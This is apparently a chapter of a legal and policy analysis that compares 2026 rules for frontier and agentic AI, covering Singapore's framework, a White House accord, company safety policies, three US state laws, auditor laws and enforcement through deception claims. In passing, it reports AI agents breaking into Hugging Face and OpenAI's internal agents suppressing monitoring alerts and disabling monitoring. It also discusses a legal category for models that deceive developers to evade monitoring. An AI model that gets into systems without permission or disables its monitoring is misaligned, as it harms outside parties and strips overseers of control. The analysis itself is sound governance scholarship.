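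Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes it as the first governance framework designed specifically for agents. The framework advises organisations to limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help end users act responsibly. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026), it applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. Compliance is voluntary, but these organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

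The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards that are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. In February 2026 it started an initiative on AI agents that includes security and ways for an agent to prove its identity and authority to act.

**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models during training and deployment and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It must also engage an independent external auditor or evaluator and have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement.

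In the accord, companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which directly addresses the break-ins of 2026. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign any part of the EU Code. The accord may have been easier to accept because it has no regulator with the power to demand documents.

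Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework share a basic method. Each company lists dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them and promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability.

The companies' safety frameworks differ in how they treat models used only internally. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach its High capability level, and also during development for those that reach its Critical level. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 extends safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, introduced regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of planned safety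 work.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The requirement to comply turns a company's description of its own safety practices into a legal duty.

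New York's RAISE Act, which amendments brought close to the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's framework and audit duties begin a year later.

The first table compares whom the instruments address and what they cover.

| Instrument | Whom it binds or addresses | Tool-using agents | Use inside the laboratory | Split between provider and deployer |
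|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | No separate rules | Yes, including training where appropriate | None; developers only |
| Hiroshima code | Developers that choose to follow it | Tool use is a risk to consider | Yes, across the lifecycle | Mainly developers |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Yes, its whole subject | No special rules for laboratories | Suggests dividing tasks among suppliers, deployers and users |
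| NIST's agent work | Anyone who adopts the standards | Yes | No special rules for laboratories | None so far |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Bars unintended hacking or access | Yes, monitoring covers training | None; developers only |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | The company that wrote each one | Through tests of autonomy and cyber skills | Yes, to differing degrees | None; developers only |
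| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | Through serious harm by models acting without oversight | Yes | None; developers only |

The second table shows what happens when something goes wrong.

| Instrument | Who checks | Deadline for reporting an incident | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Nobody in particular | None | Loss of reputation |
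| Hiroshima code | Readers of the published answers | None | Loss of reputation |
| Singapore's framework | The organisation itself | None of its own | None; other laws still apply |
| NIST's agent work | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | None | None |
| White House accord | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | None | None set by the accord |
| Company frameworks | Mainly the company, with some outside review | Whatever the company promises | Penalties under state law if the company is covered |
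| SB 53 | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Attorney General; a new state office receives reports | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 315 | Independent auditor every year from 2028; state authorities | 72 hours | Civil penalties, higher for repeat violations |

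None of the three state laws sets duties for the Lisbon firm or the hotel group. Of these instruments, Singapore's framework would help the hotel group most, because it covers what a deployer controls, such as an agent's permissions and when a person must approve its actions. The group could follow that advice in Belgium without needing anyone's permission.

### Which models and harms the states cover

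American states set the compute threshold at ten times the EU's. The hypothetical model discussed earlier, trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, is presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU AI Act, but it would need more than five times as much training compute to count as a frontier model under California's SB 53. Its developer could therefore have to give the AI Office a full risk assessment even though SB 53 does not apply to it.

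The definition of harm is even narrower. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses of more than $1 billion, in a single incident. If a euro were worth a dollar, one incident would have to divert more than 26,000 payments of €38,000 to reach that amount. The law covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be theft if a person did it, but only if the harm could reach one of these thresholds.

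State laws are clearer than EU law on internal use, where the scope of the EU's testing exclusion is disputed. SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and to send summaries of these assessments to the state. The version of the bill in the California Legislature's *SB 53* also exempts these summaries and incident reports from public records requests. This protects security details but prevents outsiders from judging how seriously a company has taken the duty.

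Illinois similarly requires large developers to send regular summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

Even so, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The law counts loss of control over a model, or theft of its parameters, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the break-in fell far short of the thresholds of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

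A fourth category comes closer, covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This could cover some later events at OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the company disclosed in early October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether OpenAI had to report this would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much the risk rose.

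California nearly had a broader law, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. SB 1047 would have treated a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho's newspaper that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. SB 1047's wording fits escaped agents much better than SB 53's, although lawyers could have argued at length over whether the attack on Hugging Face had increased the risk of harm that serious.

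### Deadlines and audits

The states also differ on how quickly developers must report. If a developer discovers that it lost control of a model and someone was hurt, but the danger has passed, it has 72 hours to report to New York and Illinois and 15 days to report to California. A developer covered by all three laws will probably prepare one report within 72 hours and send it to all three states.

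These deadlines cover a narrower range of events than the Code's, though they look strict by comparison. The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is injured, and no state law has a similar category. After the hypothetical break-in at the Antwerp freight company, the developer might have to report to EU authorities within days but not have to report to California, New York or Illinois.

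Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonised and thinks they have created a national standard in practice. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as an addition to a patchwork. The first view seems closer to what developers will experience. A developer normally sells the same model in Chicago as in Los Angeles, so it can't easily limit an audit to the Illinois version. An audit required by one large state will therefore cover most of what the developer does everywhere.

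The Illinois audit requirement is the most important difference between the three laws. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Under the White House accord, a company also promises an outside assessment, but it chooses the method and does not have to publish a report.

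An auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, which limits what even a good audit can achieve. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None sets a common level of risk above which a developer must withhold a model. A company with a lenient framework could therefore pass its audit every year, while one that sometimes failed to follow a demanding framework could face a penalty.

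### California's link between voluntary and binding rules

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two further laws that regulate people who audit AI without requiring anyone to hire them.

SB 813 requires a state agency to develop, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). To qualify, an organization must show that it can assess the risks of AI systems, employ people with enough technical knowledge and manage its conflicts of interest. The company being assessed may pay the organization market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result.

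AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of controls needed for compliance with state law without registering. Registered auditors may not check their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous twelve months. They must keep their evidence for ten years, compared with six months for a high-risk agent's logs under the AI Act.

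The auditor's report must also describe anything the auditor could not examine. For example, an agent's auditor might have seen the payment rules but not the bank's records. This information would be valuable to a buyer such as the hotel group, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company it audited, so the hotel group would have to ask for it.

The legal benefit of a voluntary audit shrank considerably while SB 813 went through the legislature:

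| Version of SB 813 | What it offered |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Civil immunity for harm caused by a model or application that a designated private body had certified |
| July 2026 | A state commission with minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for better safety |
| Enacted, September 2026 | In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

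The first version comes from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), and the second from an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law contains neither the immunity nor the commission.

An audited company can therefore use the audit as evidence. If the printing company in Turin sued in California over its corrupted files, the Lisbon firm could tell the court that an auditor had examined its agent under a recognised standard. The printing company could answer that the auditor had missed the fault, or that the firm had ignored the auditor's finding. The clause mentions only "the fact that an audit has been performed", but a sensible court would also want to know the result.

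This benefit is modest, since a court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care would often have considered such an audit anyway. The clause mainly makes it harder to argue that the audit is irrelevant. It covers the same defendants as AB 316, companies that develop, modify or use AI, so deployers could also benefit. Failing to meet one of the new standards does not by itself create liability, and AB 1405 appears to give audited companies no further advantage.

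Dropping the immunity was the right decision. An auditor examines a system at one time and in one configuration, while an agent's tools and model can change within weeks. Under the 2025 version, people harmed by a certified agent might have had no claim even if the auditor had missed something obvious. But the enacted law gives companies little reason to pay for an audit they don't need, so demand may come mainly from insurers, large customers and the Illinois law.

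Senator McNerney's office describes California's SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework". It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency then has another year to write its criteria for auditors, so a company that wants a designated auditor in early 2027 may not find one. California should at least have published those criteria by early 2028, when Illinois starts to require audits. SB 813 directs the agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable, so one audit might serve both states.

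### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy shows how a voluntary promise can change. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Supporters of voluntary commitments often cited this promise because it committed the company to a costly action under a stated condition.

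Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

Suppose two developers have promised to pause if they find a serious risk, and both discover the same one in their newest models. A three-month pause would cost each developer $1 billion if both paused, but a developer that paused alone would lose $6 billion because its customers would move to the other. A developer that expects its rival to continue therefore has a financial incentive to drop its promise. A law that binds both would reduce the cost of the pause to $1 billion each, unless customers moved to a third company that the law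 doesn't cover.

The numbers are invented, but they show why Anthropic's argument supports regulation better than it defends voluntary promises. A promise to pause has value only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage is greatest in a close race. Under the new condition, Anthropic's promise is weakest in a close race, which is when people most wanted it to hold.

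The change has some merit. Anthropic announced it openly, and an honest policy is more useful to regulators than a promise the company no longer intends to keep. Outsiders may also learn more about its models from the Risk Reports than they did from the old policy. But the reports do not oblige anyone to stop when they describe a danger.

Other developers had already made allowances for competition. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework presents its measures partly as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if other developers adopt them too.

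These conditions are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, under which companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. The commitments contain no exception for developers that are behind. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, and the commitments created no body that could object.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and, if they make a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore face a penalty for secretly ignoring a promise to pause, but it can delete that promise without breaking the law if it does so openly and explains why.

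### Speed against reliability

Supporters of voluntary codes argue that they can change as quickly as the technology. Singapore's authority, for example, updated its framework on 20 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), less than four months after its launch. By contrast, Illinois passed its audit requirement in 2026, but no developer has to comply until 2028.

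Voluntary codes have also shaped the law. In Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds, and nineteen months later California required the largest developers to publish a framework. The signatories of the White House accord acknowledge that turning their four layers into law may make sense. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

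This argument is strongest for test methods, which change too quickly for a statute to prescribe them. It is much weaker for promises to stop, delay or disclose, because a developer has the most reason to withdraw them when keeping them becomes expensive. Anthropic's change is only one case, but the competition clauses in the other frameworks suggest that the problem is not limited to Anthropic.

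Laws could reasonably settle the most burdensome decisions and leave technical methods to codes. For example, a law could require developers to report every time an agent enters an outside system without permission, and a code could explain how to monitor for this. The three state laws do almost the reverse on this point. They require companies to describe their methods in a framework, but the most relevant incidents of 2026 fell largely outside the laws' definitions.

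Even developers sometimes come to prefer firmer rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A company that has just paid for better safeguards has an interest in its competitors paying for them too, but its request may still be sincere, and legislators can use it.

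California could also achieve a lot without a new statute. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how the state implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. For example, careful state review of the internal-use summaries may matter as much as the duty to send them.

### When a public promise becomes enforceable

For the largest developers, SB 53 offers the most direct way to enforce a promise, because a company must comply with the framework it publishes. An early dispute over this duty began in September 2026, when a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments for its latest models, including for loss of control, despite committing to do so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation is unproven, and only the Attorney General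 can seek the penalty.

The penalty is also small for a company of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $60 billion takes in $1 million about every nine minutes. Several violations would cost more, and a public finding that the company had broken its own safety rules could cost even more. But the EU's maximum fine for the same company would be 1,800 times the penalty for a single violation.

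General laws against deception cover many more companies and promises. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. The state says OpenAI misled the public by promising safety while it developed and tested dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. This claim relies on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, and that claim does not depend on what the company promised. It wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

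OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Those reports could help it argue that it did not hide the risks. The state could answer that OpenAI made its promises first and published detailed disclosures only after the attack. OpenAI's statements could be false even if other laboratories have the same problem, so the court will have to compare particular statements with what the company knew when it made them.

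The law on unfair practices contains no exclusion like Article 2(8) of the AI Act, so California also doesn't have to show that the models were on the market, the question that troubles the European Commission. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta maintains that developers must prevent cyberattacks "either during model testing and development" or after release.

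At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. Its privacy cases show how this could work for AI. Facebook settled a case over broken privacy promises by accepting an FTC order in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated that order. An AI developer might likewise settle a first case by promising to improve, but that promise would then be legally binding.

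Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company misleads consumers if it breaks a firm and verifiable commitment in a code that it has publicly said it follows, and the breach is likely to affect the average consumer's decision to buy. The student in Lyon might be able to rely on this rule against a developer that advertised its adherence to a code, though he would have to show that the promise mattered to people choosing an agent. The hotel group could not rely on it, because it is not a consumer.

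The wording of a promise therefore matters a great deal:

| Invented promise | Chance of enforcing it as a deceptive statement |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Poor; nobody can measure it |
| "We aim to pause if the risks become too high" | Low; it expresses an aim and leaves the limit open |
| "An outside auditor tests every model before release" | Good, if the company releases a model without such a test |
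| "Our test environments have no internet access" | Good, if this was untrue when the company said it |

This gives companies an incentive to make fewer or vaguer promises, and their lawyers may advise them to do so. SB 53 partly counters that incentive by requiring large developers to publish a framework on specified subjects, but a developer can cover every subject in cautious language. Regulators can also discourage vagueness by treating a clear promise that a company kept as evidence in its favour.

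Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a separate voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release but did not plan to publish the details. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know them. Customers can hardly claim that a company misled them by breaking a promise they never saw. The accord of 29 September is public, so a signatory that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor could face a claim for deception. A signatory that was slow to appoint an auditor would be harder to pursue, because the four layers have no start date.

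Business customers can avoid much of this uncertainty by putting a promise in a contract. The Lisbon firm could attach a dated copy of the developer's safety framework to its agreement and ask for 60 days' notice before the developer weakens it, plus the right to leave without penalty. A large developer might refuse to freeze its policy for one customer, but giving notice and a right to leave would be a small burden. The hotel group could in turn require the Lisbon firm to follow the parts of Singapore's framework on permissions and human approval, and an ordinary Belgian court could enforce that promise.
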